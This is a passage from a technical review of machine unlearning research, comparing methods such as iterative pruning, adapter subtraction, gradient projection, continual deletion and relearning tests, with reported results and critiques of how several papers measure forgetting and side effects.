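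On OPT-1.3B, an older language model from Meta, the single pass was ahead at first by little more than the statistical error. With heavier single-pass pruning, coding accuracy started to rise again. Pochinkov and Schoots considered iteration slightly better overall and used it for most of their experiments. The likely explanation is that scores from the intact model are good enough for a small edit but become misleading after a large one. That would also be a reason to recompute adapters after a subtraction with a coefficient of 3 to 5, though the evidence is a single pair of curves on one model.

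They also found that repeating an edit can quickly damage a model. On Llama 2 7B, a single step deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. Toxic outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second such step, perplexity rose above 100,000. They suspect that the pruning had reached a few neurons that the whole model depends on. Because one more step can do this much damage, small steps are safer only if someone checks the model after each one.

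A more recent experiment favours a single pass. *PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) combines unlearning with making an image classifier smaller. The method first trains the network with ascent on the forget set, descent on the retain set and a penalty that shrinks the parts most involved with the forget set. It then deletes half of the channels in each layer and finishes with more ascent and descent.

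The iteration test split the first two stages into several rounds while keeping the total number of training steps the same. The classifier had to forget a random half of CIFAR-10. The reference is a model retrained without that half and then pruned, and the gap is the average difference from this reference in forget, retain and test accuracy. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Rounds | Error on forget set | Test accuracy | Gap |
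|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 7.60 | 92.20 | |
| 1 | 7.44 | 92.22 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 7.02 | 92.69 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 92.77 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 7.15 | 92.69 | 0.31 |

With more rounds, the model made fewer errors on the forget set than the reference, so it had forgotten slightly too little. It was also slightly more accurate on new images, which many users would count as an advantage. The gaps are small in absolute terms but large relative to what unlearning can achieve here, because pruning with no unlearning gives a gap of only 0.78.

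Tuning may explain the result, because Tai and colleagues had searched for the best frequency of forget updates using the single-round version. Changing that frequency alone moved the gap from 0.06 to 0.26 or 0.70, as much as changing the number of rounds did. Searching separately for each number of rounds might remove the difference.

They also tried updating the scores for each part's involvement with the forget set as training went on. This gave a gap of 0.30, compared with 0.06 when they computed the scores once from the original model. Pochinkov and Schoots found the opposite for heavy pruning. The two results may be compatible, because ascent had already begun to change the forget gradients used to compute the updated scores, whereas Pochinkov and Schoots did no training between deletions.

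### Several different edits, each made once

A method can also have many stages without repeating any of them. During the ascent, *MAAT* removes the part of each forget update that conflicts with the retain set. It then deletes some of the adapter's directions, applies the partial subtraction described earlier, and ends with a repair on the retain set.

Its main test implants facts in Llama 3.2-3B with an adapter, then tries to remove half of them. Another language model judges whether each answer still contains the fact. With MAAT, the model forgot 77.4% of the forget set and kept 71.6% of the retain set. When the adapter was fully negated, the model forgot 99.8% of the forget set but kept only 0.4% of the retain set.

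This contrast is weak evidence about one-shot unlearning. The adapter held both the forget and retain facts, so subtracting it with a coefficient of 1 appears to restore the model from before it learned either. Subtracting an adapter trained only on the forget set would have been a fairer test. On TOFU, MAAT was also barely ahead of ordinary retain-set fine-tuning, with 67.5% forgotten and 46.6% kept, compared with 67.0% and 45.1% for fine-tuning.

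A smaller experiment, with 100 forget and 100 retain questions, varied the stages and was more informative. With ascent, deletion and a simple repair, forgetting was 48% and retention 83%. A stronger repair raised retention to 90% but lowered forgetting to 43%, even though it included a term meant to keep the model uncertain about the forgotten answers. The model's answers on the forget set also shared more words with the original facts. Adding the partial subtraction before the repair raised forgetting to 71% and lowered retention to 76%.

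## How overlap between forgotten and retained abilities causes side effects

An edit that raises the forget loss also changes the retain loss if both losses depend on the same weights. For a small step, the two gradients predict the size of this side effect. As before, let $g_F$ and $g_R$ be the gradients of the forget and retain losses. An ascent step of size $a$ moves the weights by $a\,g_F$, so the retain loss changes by about

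$$a\;g_R \cdot g_F.$$

The inner product $g_R \cdot g_F$ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is positive, the forgetting step damages the retained abilities. If it is zero, the step does not change the retain loss, and if it is negative, the step lowers that loss.

The same step raises the forget loss by about $a\,\|g_F\|^2$. The damage per unit of forgetting is therefore

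$$\frac{g_R \cdot g_F}{\|g_F\|^2},$$

and the step size has cancelled out. A smaller step does less damage but also forgets less, in the same proportion.

A smaller step makes the prediction more accurate because the largest term that the rule leaves out, $\tfrac12 a^2\, g_F^{\top} H_R\, g_F$, shrinks with the square of the step size $a$. Here $H_R$ is the retain Hessian. Suppose the forget gradient is $(3, 4)$ everywhere, the retain gradient starts at $(1, 0)$, and the retain loss has curvature 10 in the first direction and none in the second.

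| Step size | Predicted rise in retain loss | Actual rise | Rise in forget loss | Damage per unit of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.300 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0345 | 0.25 | 0.138 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003045 | 0.025 | 0.122 |

As the step size shrinks, the ratio falls from 0.300 toward 0.12, but never below it. Even this improvement disappears when the steps add up, because a hundred steps of 0.001 in the same direction end at the same weights as one step of 0.1 and so do the same total damage. Small steps reduce side effects only if someone adjusts the later steps based on the results of earlier ones.

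In a well-trained model, the average gradient on retained examples may be near zero, in which case the rule predicts no average damage at first. Individual retained examples usually still have nonzero gradients, so some get worse while others improve.

The rule also applies to adapters. Subtracting a forget adapter $\tau_f$ with coefficient $\mu$ changes the retain loss by about $-\mu\,g_R \cdot \tau_f$, and adding a retain adapter $\tau_r$ with coefficient $\lambda$ changes the forget loss by about $\lambda\,g_F \cdot \tau_r$. Each side effect depends on how the adapter aligns with the gradient of the other objective.

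### Are the two adapters orthogonal?

Xie and colleagues compared the adapters with each other instead. For each layer they took the $k = 8$ strongest output directions of the retain adapter and of the forget adapter, put them in matrices $U_1$ and $U_2$, and computed

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\big\|U_1^{\top}U_2\big\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The average over layers was 0.048 for toxicity and 0.040 for both coding and entity recognition. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1 and conclude that the adapters occupy largely orthogonal subspaces, which is their reason for merging them by plain addition and subtraction.

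The highest possible score is about 0.354, not 1. When the two sets of directions span the same space, $U_1^{\top}U_2$ is an $8 \times 8$ rotation or reflection with norm $\sqrt8$, so the score is $\sqrt8/8 \approx 0.354$. Two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the width of this model, score about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. The measured scores are 11% to 14% of the maximum and 2.5 to 3 times the random level. For a matrix with only 1,024 output dimensions, the random level would be 0.031, so the excess over chance depends on which matrices the adapters change.

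It is still fair to call the two subspaces "largely orthogonal", because the scores correspond to an average squared cosine of 1% to 2% between them. But the same scores could come from a single pair of directions with a cosine of 0.3 to 0.4 and no other overlap. The measure also weights strong and weak directions equally.

The bigger problem is that a retain adapter can be orthogonal to the forget adapter and still interfere with it by lowering the forget loss. This can happen because the forget adapter results from a long training run and doesn't necessarily point along the forget gradient. In the entity-recognition test described earlier, one retain merge did this, raising F1 on people from 0.052 to 0.213.

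Xie and colleagues repeated that merge with a penalty that pushed the retain adapter away from the forget adapter's subspace. F1 on people rose further, to 0.237, and mean F1 on the four kept types fell from 0.499 to 0.482. They infer that the penalty was unnecessary because the adapters were already orthogonal enough. A more natural reading is that this kind of orthogonality doesn't measure the relevant interference. Finding people and finding organisations both require the model to read a passage, pick out names and return a list, so repairing one ability can restore the other.

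### Training models with different amounts of overlap

Side effects might also depend on the data or unlearning method, so it helps to hold both fixed and vary the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, did this with six small language models of 254 million weights each. They trained all six on English Wikipedia and used biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, as the forget set.

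One of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer were reserved for biology, to separate it from other topics. Biology articles updated only this reserved part, and a tenth of the other articles trained the model with it switched off. The six models trained this way for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their steps. As this share rose, the models' internal activations on biology and other text grew further apart on three measures of distance, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%.

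The researchers then unlearned biology from every model with three methods and compared how much retain loss had risen once forget loss had risen by 0.4. The first method, weighted gradient ascent, is a version of gradient difference that gives more weight to forget-set tokens the model predicts confidently. With it, retain loss rose about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the ordinary one. The difference was also about fourfold with RMU, although RMU did little damage to any of the models. The third method pushes the weights away from their original values while training on retain data. With this method, the ordinary model's retain damage was only 1.3 times that of the most separated models, and the error ranges overlapped.

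This is good evidence that overlap inside a model causes side effects. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties too. One likely candidate is where the model stores its knowledge of biology, since the method also concentrates it in a few known places. It would take another experiment to tell whether separation or concentration helped more. Developers also can't use this approach on a model they have already trained, so they have to work around whatever overlap it has.

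### Measuring and projecting between edits

Repeated editing lets a developer measure the model after each edit and adjust the next one. The merge rules of *Reveal and Release* use such measurements to rescale the adapters. Rescaling leaves an adapter's direction unchanged, so it can't improve the first-order ratio of damage to forgetting. Stopping the edits limits the total damage but can't improve that ratio either. Projection changes the direction by removing the part of the forget step that would affect the retained data.

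Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, add projection to existing unlearning methods. Their version, GU, works like this:

1. Compute gradients on a small batch of retain examples, for the weights that the method will edit.
2. Convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one. Together they span the retain-gradient subspace.
3. Compute the forget gradient at the same weights and subtract its projection onto that subspace.
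4. Take a step along what remains, together with an ordinary descent step on the retain loss.
5. Recompute everything at the new weights and repeat.

In the example above, the forget gradient $(3, 4)$ has the component $(3, 0)$ along the retain gradient. Removing it leaves $(0, 4)$, whose inner product with the retain gradient is zero, so the update does not change the retain loss to first order. The forget loss now rises by $16a$ instead of $25a$, so forgetting takes longer.

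Projecting against several gradients, rather than their average, protects each example in the batch and not only the average. The projection also has to account for how the optimiser rescales the step. If the retain gradient is $(1, 1)$, a step along $(1, -1)$ is safe because it is orthogonal to that gradient, but an optimiser like Adam might halve the second entry. The resulting step, $(1, -0.5)$, has an inner product of 0.5 with the retain gradient, so it is no longer orthogonal. GU avoids this by measuring orthogonality in the geometry that the optimiser's rescaling creates.

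For a projected forget step of size $\rho$ without the repair, Zhou and colleagues bound the rise in retain loss by a multiple of $\rho^2$. Splitting the same total movement into $N$ steps and recomputing the projection each time reduces the bound on the total rise in proportion to $1/N$. Merging a fully trained adapter is one large step by comparison, so even a perfect projection at the starting point gives little assurance about the retain loss at the end.

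Another difficulty in applying GU to adapter subtraction is that GU takes its retain gradients from the divergence between the current and original models' predictions. Before any edit the two models are identical, so this divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The projection therefore removes nothing until the model has changed. In an iterated adapter method, this would leave the first subtraction unprotected, and that subtraction had the largest coefficient in Xie and colleagues' main runs.

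On TOFU, GU usually improved retention. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained with GradDiff to forget 5% of the fictional authors, it scored 0.290 on extracting retained facts. Adding GU raised this to 0.464 with no change in forgetting. But the model had scored 0.924 before unlearning, so even with GU its score fell by about half.

Protecting retained abilities can also weaken forgetting. On WMDP's questions about cyberattacks, weighted gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 44.5% to 24.6%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. With GU, MMLU accuracy was 55.0%, but mainly because the projection prevented most of the forgetting, leaving accuracy on the hazardous questions at 38.2%.

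### Projecting the repair instead

Projecting the retain gradient instead, as BLUR does, can keep a repair from restoring what the model forgot. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) tested descent along the projected retain gradient, with no separate forget step, on image generators. They also tested plain alternation between single ascent and descent steps of equal size, which destroyed both of the smaller models. A generator of handwritten digits produced unrecognisable images, and a generator of faces produced blank white ones. A smaller ascent step might have prevented this, but switching between ascent and descent after every step was not enough on its own.

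Projected descent preserved image quality, but unlearning was slow. After 659 steps, it had reduced the share of male faces from 29% to about 4%, still above the 2% target. Mandal and Gottwald's own method, UNO, reached the target within five steps. It adds a penalty to the retain loss, based on the squared cosine between the forget and retain gradients. This steers the model towards weights where the two gradients are perpendicular.

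Side effects are hardest to repair when retained examples closely resemble the forget set. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) split the retain set into examples closely related to the forget set (*adjacent*) and the rest (*remote*). They trained an image classifier on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, then tried to make it forget aquarium fish. The other four kinds of fish were adjacent, and the remaining 95 fine-grained categories were remote.

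The method has two stages. The first raises the forget loss while holding the remote retain loss at its original level, and allows performance on the adjacent images to get worse. The second lowers the adjacent loss by gradient descent, after removing the parts of its gradient that lie along the forget and remote gradients.

With plain projection, the average forget loss stayed steady in the second stage, but accuracy on the forgotten images gradually rose again. If the losses on two forgotten images change from 4 each to 0.1 and 7.9, the average is still 4, but the model recognises the first image again. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a penalty on changes in the whole distribution of forget losses. It sorts the losses and compares them, rank by rank, with the sorted losses at the end of the first stage. Accuracy on the forgotten training images was 18.9% without the penalty and zero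 with it.

The table gives accuracy on test images. DELETE is a method that trains the model to imitate altered versions of its own predictions.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Remote classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| SCRUB | 7.0% | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Two-stage method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

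DELETE's results look much better when averaged over all 99 retained categories. That average fell only from 85.1% to 78.9%, although the model had lost the ability to recognize almost every kind of fish.

The two-stage method was less successful on photographs of celebrities, where the forgotten group differed from the adjacent examples only in age and glasses. Accuracy on forgotten training images fell to 1.9%, but accuracy on new images from the same group was still 25.5%. Accuracy on the adjacent examples fell from 89.9% to 75.1%. The method also requires someone to identify the adjacent examples in advance.

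### When forgetting and retaining conflict

If the forget gradient lies entirely inside the retain-gradient subspace, projection removes all of it and leaves no update for forgetting. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict between forgetting and retaining one direction at a time. It adds the gradients of a forgetting loss and a retain loss, both to be minimised, and splits the sum for each weight matrix into its singular directions, which are perpendicular and ranked by strength.

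They prove that if the two gradients oppose each other strongly enough along one of these directions, any sufficiently small step along it that improves one objective must worsen the other. Shrinking the step further makes the trade-off smaller but doesn't remove it. The only options are to accept the damage or not update along that direction.

They also show that such conflicts tend to appear in directions that are weak in the summed gradient. A direction can be weak there because neither objective uses it or because two strong gradients cancel. If the combined strength is at most a fraction $\rho$ of the sum of the two separate strengths, the cosine between the gradients is at most $2\rho^2 - 1$. For $\rho = 0.1$, this bound is $-0.98$, so the gradients point in almost opposite directions. Their method therefore drops the weakest directions from every update and by default keeps the strongest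 70%.

Adding this to an existing method brought image classifiers closer to retrained ones. The gain came from stronger forgetting, although the argument for dropping conflicting directions is that it protects retained abilities. When the classifier had to forget a tenth of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the average gap from retraining fell from 7.4 to 5.4 points. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 74.1% to 56.5%, much closer to the retrained model's 59.4%, but test accuracy also fell, from 53.3% to 51.3%, further below the retrained model's 59.9%.

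### Damage outside the retain set

All of these controls use retain gradients or retain scores, so they can only respond to damage that shows up on the retain data. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for damage outside the retain data. They used four methods to unlearn harmful material from seven-billion-parameter models, then tested the unlearned models on harmless questions that the original models could answer.

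They wrote one set of questions, such as an ordinary question about virology, around keywords from the forget data. For the other set, they trained a separate language model with reinforcement learning to write valid questions that the unlearned model answered badly. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the last two columns show how many answers got the lowest grade.

| Method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Keyword questions | Searched questions |
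|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent, descent and random answers | 53.5% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Ascent, with retain predictions held in place | 53.5% | 51.6% | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPO with retain descent | 53.5% | 53.6% | 31.7% | 82.3% |
| RMU | 58.5% | 57.4% | 45.7% | 98.7% |

The last column shows that such failures exist and are easy to find. It doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use, because the search kept only questions that had produced gibberish. The keyword questions give a better idea of how common the failures are, because nobody selected them for making the model fail. MMLU scores hardly reflect either kind of damage.

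The coding experiment in *Reveal and Release* could have the same problem. Its repair data and utility score both come from GSM8K, so the score would not show damage to other abilities.

Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the damage. One method used ordinary gradient descent to train the first model in the table on the questions it had failed. This eliminated the lowest grades on the keyword questions, but 10% of the model's answers to the forget prompts became harmful again, and 65.5% of the questions found in a new search got the lowest grade. Another method kept the model's predictions on the failed questions close to the original model's. This left fewer new failures (15.0%) but made 90% of the answers to the forget prompts harmful.

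They then added the failed questions to the retain set, unlearned again, searched for new failures and repeated this for three rounds. The share of keyword questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2%, then to 27.6%. Among the questions found by each new search, it stayed between 87% and 95%. So the process didn't settle, even with measurement after every round. Keeping the retain set at 817 examples may have made this worse, because the added questions displaced most of the original ones.

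A better retain set can still help a lot. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built one with questions ranging from closely to distantly related to the topic to be forgotten. For the *Challenger* disaster, the closest questions are about the space shuttle's other flights, and more distant ones are about other accidents and missions. Others share only a word with the topic, such as a question about the Challenger Deep in the Pacific Ocean, or only the form of a forget question.

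The researchers first used GradDiff and an earlier dataset to make a three-billion-weight Llama model forget the shuttle disaster. Retention rose from 27.7% to 44.9% on that dataset's own test, which reuses the retain questions from training. But on the new questions, accuracy fell from 44% to zero for the shuttle's other history, from 70% to 42% for questions that share a word, and from 86% to 64% for general knowledge.

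Training with the new data and the same method raised average accuracy on retained questions from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. It also reduced the share of target facts that the model still revealed under at least one phrasing from 16% to 4%. With another method, NPO, the new data reduced that share from 96% to 12% but didn't improve accuracy on retained questions, which went from 40.8% to 39.8%.

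## What builds up over many edits, and how lasting the forgetting is

Xie and colleagues edit a model several times to remove one ability, so each edit can target whatever the earlier ones missed. A company that handles deletion requests also edits its model repeatedly, but each request covers different data. Later edits therefore don't target the data from earlier requests, and may even restore the model's knowledge of it.

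The goal in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) is that after any number of deletion requests, the model should behave like one retrained without any of the deleted items. The developer discards each item after handling its request, so it can't repeat that unlearning later. *ICCU* (2026) adds that the order of the requests should not affect the result.

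The inner-product rule for side effects also predicts that an ascent step for a new request will reverse some of the forgetting from an old one if the two requests' forget gradients have a negative inner product. Every repair can also bring back any earlier target that resembles the retained data.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses projection to constrain this interference and protect the earlier deletions. On TOFU and RWKU, adding the projection preserved more utility than using the same unlearning losses alone, without weakening forgetting.

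### A hundred deletions in a row

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested a much longer series of deletions in *ICU-Bench*. They invented 1,000 people, each with a medical report or a labour contract, and trained two models that handle images and text to memorise these documents. They then deleted seven people at a time from the models, over 100 successive tasks.

The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on questions that come with a document image. The forget columns cover the current batch of deletions. The model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored about 90% on both sets before unlearning. MMUnlearner is designed for multimodal models, and MANU suppresses neurons associated with the forget set.

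| Tasks done | GradDiff, forget | GradDiff, retain | MMUnlearner, forget | MMUnlearner, retain | MANU, forget | MANU, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.2 | 81.8 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 88.2 | 71.5 |
| 10 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 45.8 | 67.6 | 71.9 | 71.5 |
| 20 | 21.8 | 60.0 | 48.5 | 66.1 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 47.8 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 23.9 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 25.3 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 42.7 | 21.8 | 25.2 |

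GradDiff hardly affected the first seven people. Much of the apparent success of its later deletions was general damage, because accuracy on the retained people also fell by almost half. The accuracy gap between retained and deleted people peaked at 38 points at 20 tasks and shrank to 20 points by the end. On text-only questions, the final model answered 66.7% correctly about deleted people and 67.5% about retained ones, so almost no gap remained. MANU's gap on image questions never exceeded four points, so it was forgetting retained people about as much as deleted ones.

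Plain ascent and NPO broke this model by the tenth task. None of the other methods reliably preserved general abilities either. On an outside test of questions about ordinary images, MMUnlearner lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 76.8% to 68.0% and LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 69.3% to 12.1%. GradDiff lowered Qwen's score much more, to 44.7%, and LLaVA's much less, to 63.6%.

To measure how much earlier forgetting comes undone, Wang and colleagues hide the private fields in the documents of everyone deleted so far and ask the model about them again. They average the rises in accuracy from one batch of ten tasks to the next, counting falls as zero. For MMUnlearner, this *forgetting rebound* was 1.95 points over the first 50 tasks and 5.45 over all 100, which means the rises added up to roughly 50 points over the whole series, with falls in between. For GradDiff it went from 0.51 to 0.28, but that model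 was losing its knowledge of everyone, so it had less to rebound.

Average accuracy on earlier targets can mislead because the set of targets grows with every batch. If the newest members are less thoroughly forgotten than the older ones, the average rises even if the model has recovered no forgotten data. Following one fixed group avoids this problem. For the first seven people, accuracy partly recovered at some later checkpoints under MMUnlearner and under gradient ascent that holds predictions on retained data in place, so some of the rebound is real.

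Unlearning can go much better over a short series of edits. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) splits one TOFU forget set of 400 examples into five rounds of 80, and its method's results on the forget set stay close to those of a retrained model throughout.

*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on up to 300 unlearning requests. It scored how closely an edited model matched one trained only on the retained data, with separate scores for the forget and retain sets and 1 meaning a perfect match. On Llama-3-8B, plain gradient ascent scored zero on both sets by the 60th request, and NPO had fallen to 0.12 and 0.09 by the 300th. The paper's own method, FIT, fell from 0.90 and 0.88 after 60 requests to 0.73 and 0.71 after 300.

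FIT skips text that repeats earlier requests, picks a harsher or gentler loss for each request, and edits only the quarter of the layers that matter most to that request. When Xu and colleagues let it edit every layer, the final scores dropped to 0.40 and 0.48. They describe a trade-off in which moving the weights too far makes the model collapse, while moving them too little lets others recover the deleted knowledge.

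### Starting from the edited model or the original

A developer who unlearns by subtracting learned changes can train each change from the latest edited model or from the original. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, an early method for removing books, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the latest edited model. They train it on each new book and subtract the resulting change with a merge coefficient of 1. To stabilise this, they also train on mismatched passages and update only the weights with the largest gradients. They use no retain set.

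One study removed ten books one by one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and six from Mistral-7B. Restricting which weights could change slowed the loss of general ability, while plain negation eventually collapsed on both models. With every unlearning method tested, books removed earlier re-emerged at some later steps.

When forget changes are recomputed, they can grow wherever the targets overlap, as they do with a single target. The books overlap because they all contain ordinary English prose. In the earlier quadratic example, one subtraction with coefficient 1 roughly doubled the distance from the optimum, so ten subtractions along a shared direction would multiply that distance by nearly a thousand.

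Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, always go back to the original model. For each request they:

1. Fine-tune the original model on the new forget set and reverse the sign of the change.
2. Set all but the largest entries to zero and store the result.
3. Take a vote at each weight, by adding up the stored entries and noting the sign of the sum.
4. Average only the nonzero entries that have the winning sign.
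5. Multiply the result by 0.7 and add it to the original weights.

Suppose three requests have entries of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.8 at the same weight. Their sum is positive (0.3), so the merge averages only the positive entries and gives 0.55. A plain average of all three would be 0.1, and most of the first two requests' effect would disappear. The drawback is that the third request's change to this weight is dropped.

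With this design, the order of the requests doesn't matter, apart from randomness in training. No combined entry can exceed the largest single one, so the edit can't grow without limit.

Lin and colleagues tested it by removing five ImageNet classes in sequence from two versions of CLIP. The table shows percentage accuracy after the fifth removal.

| Model | Edit | Highest on any deleted class | Retained classes |
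|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | None | 90 | 59.4 |
| | Repeated ascent | 14 | 44.0 |
| | Plain average of vectors | 34 | 57.8 |
| | CATA | 2 | 54.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 88 | 71.7 |
| | Repeated ascent | 10 | 6.0 |
| | Plain average of vectors | 46 | 71.3 |
| | CATA | 10 | 70.2 |

These are large gains over repeated ascent. In a longer run on ViT-B/32, accuracy after ten requests was at most 6% on each deleted class and 55.2% on retained classes.

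It is less clear that resolving conflicts explains the advantage over plain averaging. If only one of five requests has a nonzero entry at some weight, a plain average divides that entry by five, while CATA keeps its full value. Plain averaging therefore weakens every edit as requests accumulate, even when none of them conflict. A better control would average all the nonzero entries at each weight without taking a vote.

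CATA also doesn't always prevent old knowledge from returning. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-L/14, accuracy on the first deleted class rose from zero to 26% after the second request and fell to 4% only after the fifth. Accuracy on retained classes fell from 74.9% to 50.6%.

The theory behind CATA assumes a version of the gradient analogy, namely that each stored vector lies within a distance $\delta$ of the negative gradient at the original weights. For $T$ requests with convex losses, Lin and colleagues bound the total excess loss, compared with the best fixed weights, by

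$$R(L+\delta)\sqrt{T} + 2\beta R^2 T + 2R\delta T,$$

where $R$ limits the distance between weights, $L$ the slope of the losses and $\beta$ their curvature. The last two terms grow in proportion to $T$, so the bound on the average excess per request never shrinks to zero. The middle term would remain even if every vector were a perfect gradient, because it comes from using gradients at the original weights when the model has moved elsewhere.

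Going back to the original model also means that the developer must keep that model, which still contains everything people asked to have deleted, along with a growing store of vectors. Training from the edited model avoids storing either and bases each update on what the model currently contains, but it risks growth and drift. The tests of CATA don't include negation recomputed from the edited model, so they can't show which starting point is better.

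### Does brief training bring the knowledge back?

A model may score badly on the forget set because it has lost the knowledge or because it has stopped using it. To tell which, researchers train the edited model a little more and measure how fast the knowledge returns. Training on the forget set is the harshest test. Training on other data tests whether ordinary later fine-tuning would undo the forgetting.

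*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* turns the speed of relearning into a score. If $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps of training on the forget set, the *relearning convergence delay* is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[E(\theta_t) - E^*\right],$$

where $E$ is the error on the forget set and $E^*$ is the error once the model has fully relearned it. A model whose excess error runs 0.8, 0.2, 0 scores 1.0, and one that runs 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0 scores 2.3. They look equally forgetful before the test, but the first relearns much faster.

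The score depends on both how fast the model relearns and how large its error is at the start. If the excess error halves at every step, its sum over all steps is twice its starting value, so doubling the initial error doubles the score without slowing relearning. A very high score isn't always desirable either, because for data removal the edited model should relearn about as fast as the retrained one.

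The paper's method uses the smaller forget step mentioned earlier, shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and adds random noise. The shrinking and noise are meant to delay relearning by making the forget loss harder to descend. The smaller step is not meant to do this, and according to the paper's analysis, a larger forget step removes more of the data's influence.

After unlearning with this method, image classifiers were slow to relearn what they had forgotten, and their results were close to those of retrained models. When half of Tiny ImageNet had to be forgotten, the average gap from the retrained model was 3.1 points with ascent, 2.6 with noise, and 2.8 with both, compared with 6.6 for ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set.

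On image generators, the method shortened the relearning delay it is meant to lengthen. Adding noise to ESD, an existing unlearning method, cut the share of nude images from 41% to 22%, but it also cut the delay from 538 to 524. Adding ascent without noise cut the delay to 527. The paper suggests this happened because the generators relearned with Adam, while the theory covers relearning by gradient descent. Someone trying to restore the content would probably use Adam too.

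### Avoiding damage or repairing it

In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, Sondej and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments on language models. With almost every method, the forget loss rose as intended, but fine-tuning usually restored the knowledge almost immediately. They attribute this to edits that damage more than the targeted knowledge. When they made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, it also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The edit had apparently damaged something general, perhaps the model's grasp of the word "capital". Training on other capitals could plausibly repair that damage and restore the fact about Paris too.

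They argue that preventing this damage is better than repairing it on a retain set afterwards, because repair takes a lot of computation and misses some of the damage. Their method, *disruption masking*, updates a weight only if the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient have the same sign for that weight. For example, if the unlearning gradient is $(1, -2)$ and the retain gradient is $(1, 1)$, both for losses to minimise, projection changes the unlearning gradient to $(1.5, -1.5)$, which leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. Masking changes it to $(1, 0)$, which lowers the retain loss. In their tests, projection helped, but masking helped more.

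One method combined masking with meta-learning, in which a copy of the model keeps relearning the unwanted ability so that the unlearning gradient can act on it again. This beat TAR, the best earlier method tested, by 40%. Locating the relevant parts of the model only once worked about as well as meta-learning at first, but the location later became outdated. This is some evidence for recomputing edits rather than relying for long on changes computed from the original model. Iterated negation might share some of this benefit, because training a new forget adapter on the edited model also revives the ability before each subtraction.

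In the comments, a reader questioned a plot in which ordinary unlearning with repair had badly damaged retained performance, arguing that the retain loss should barely rise with well-chosen settings. The respondent mostly agreed, saying that a smaller forget rate would let the repair keep up better, though not perfectly, but training would take much longer. The respondent suggested restating the advantage as less computation for the same forgetting and damage.

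That claim is weaker than the original, and it makes the case for small steps depend partly on how much computation each method needs. The two sides still disagree about whether slow repair eventually fixes all the damage. Answering that would require giving the repair method much more computation and then comparing relearning at equal damage. The reader also questioned whether the relearning tests ran long enough, and was promised fuller curves in reply.

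### Why rounding can undo small edits

Developers often save memory by rounding a model's weights to fewer bits, which is called *quantisation*. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values.

Suppose each weight is rounded to the nearest 0.1. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.523 to 0.519, it still rounds to 0.5, so rounding erases the edit. If an edit moves a weight across a rounding boundary, the rounded value changes by a full 0.1. When the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, an edit of 0.004 moves only 4% of them across. Rounding therefore replaces a small, coordinated change in every weight with large changes in a few, which may not have the same effect.

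Many small edits are safer than one only if they add up. Ten edits of 0.004 in the same direction make 40% of the weights cross. But if a repair reverses 0.003 of each edit, the total movement is only 0.01 and 10% cross. Without knowing the size of the adapters in *Reveal and Release*, we can't tell from its scores how much of the forgetting would survive.

*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the effect of 4-bit rounding on Llama 2 7B after unlearning the MUSE news articles. GradDiff had changed the weights by 0.00003 on average. With one scale for the whole model, neighbouring 4-bit values were 0.268 apart, and more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. Practical methods use a separate scale for each small group of weights, which puts the values closer together. For a group ranging from −0.05 to 0.05, the spacing would be about 0.006, still 200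 times the average change.

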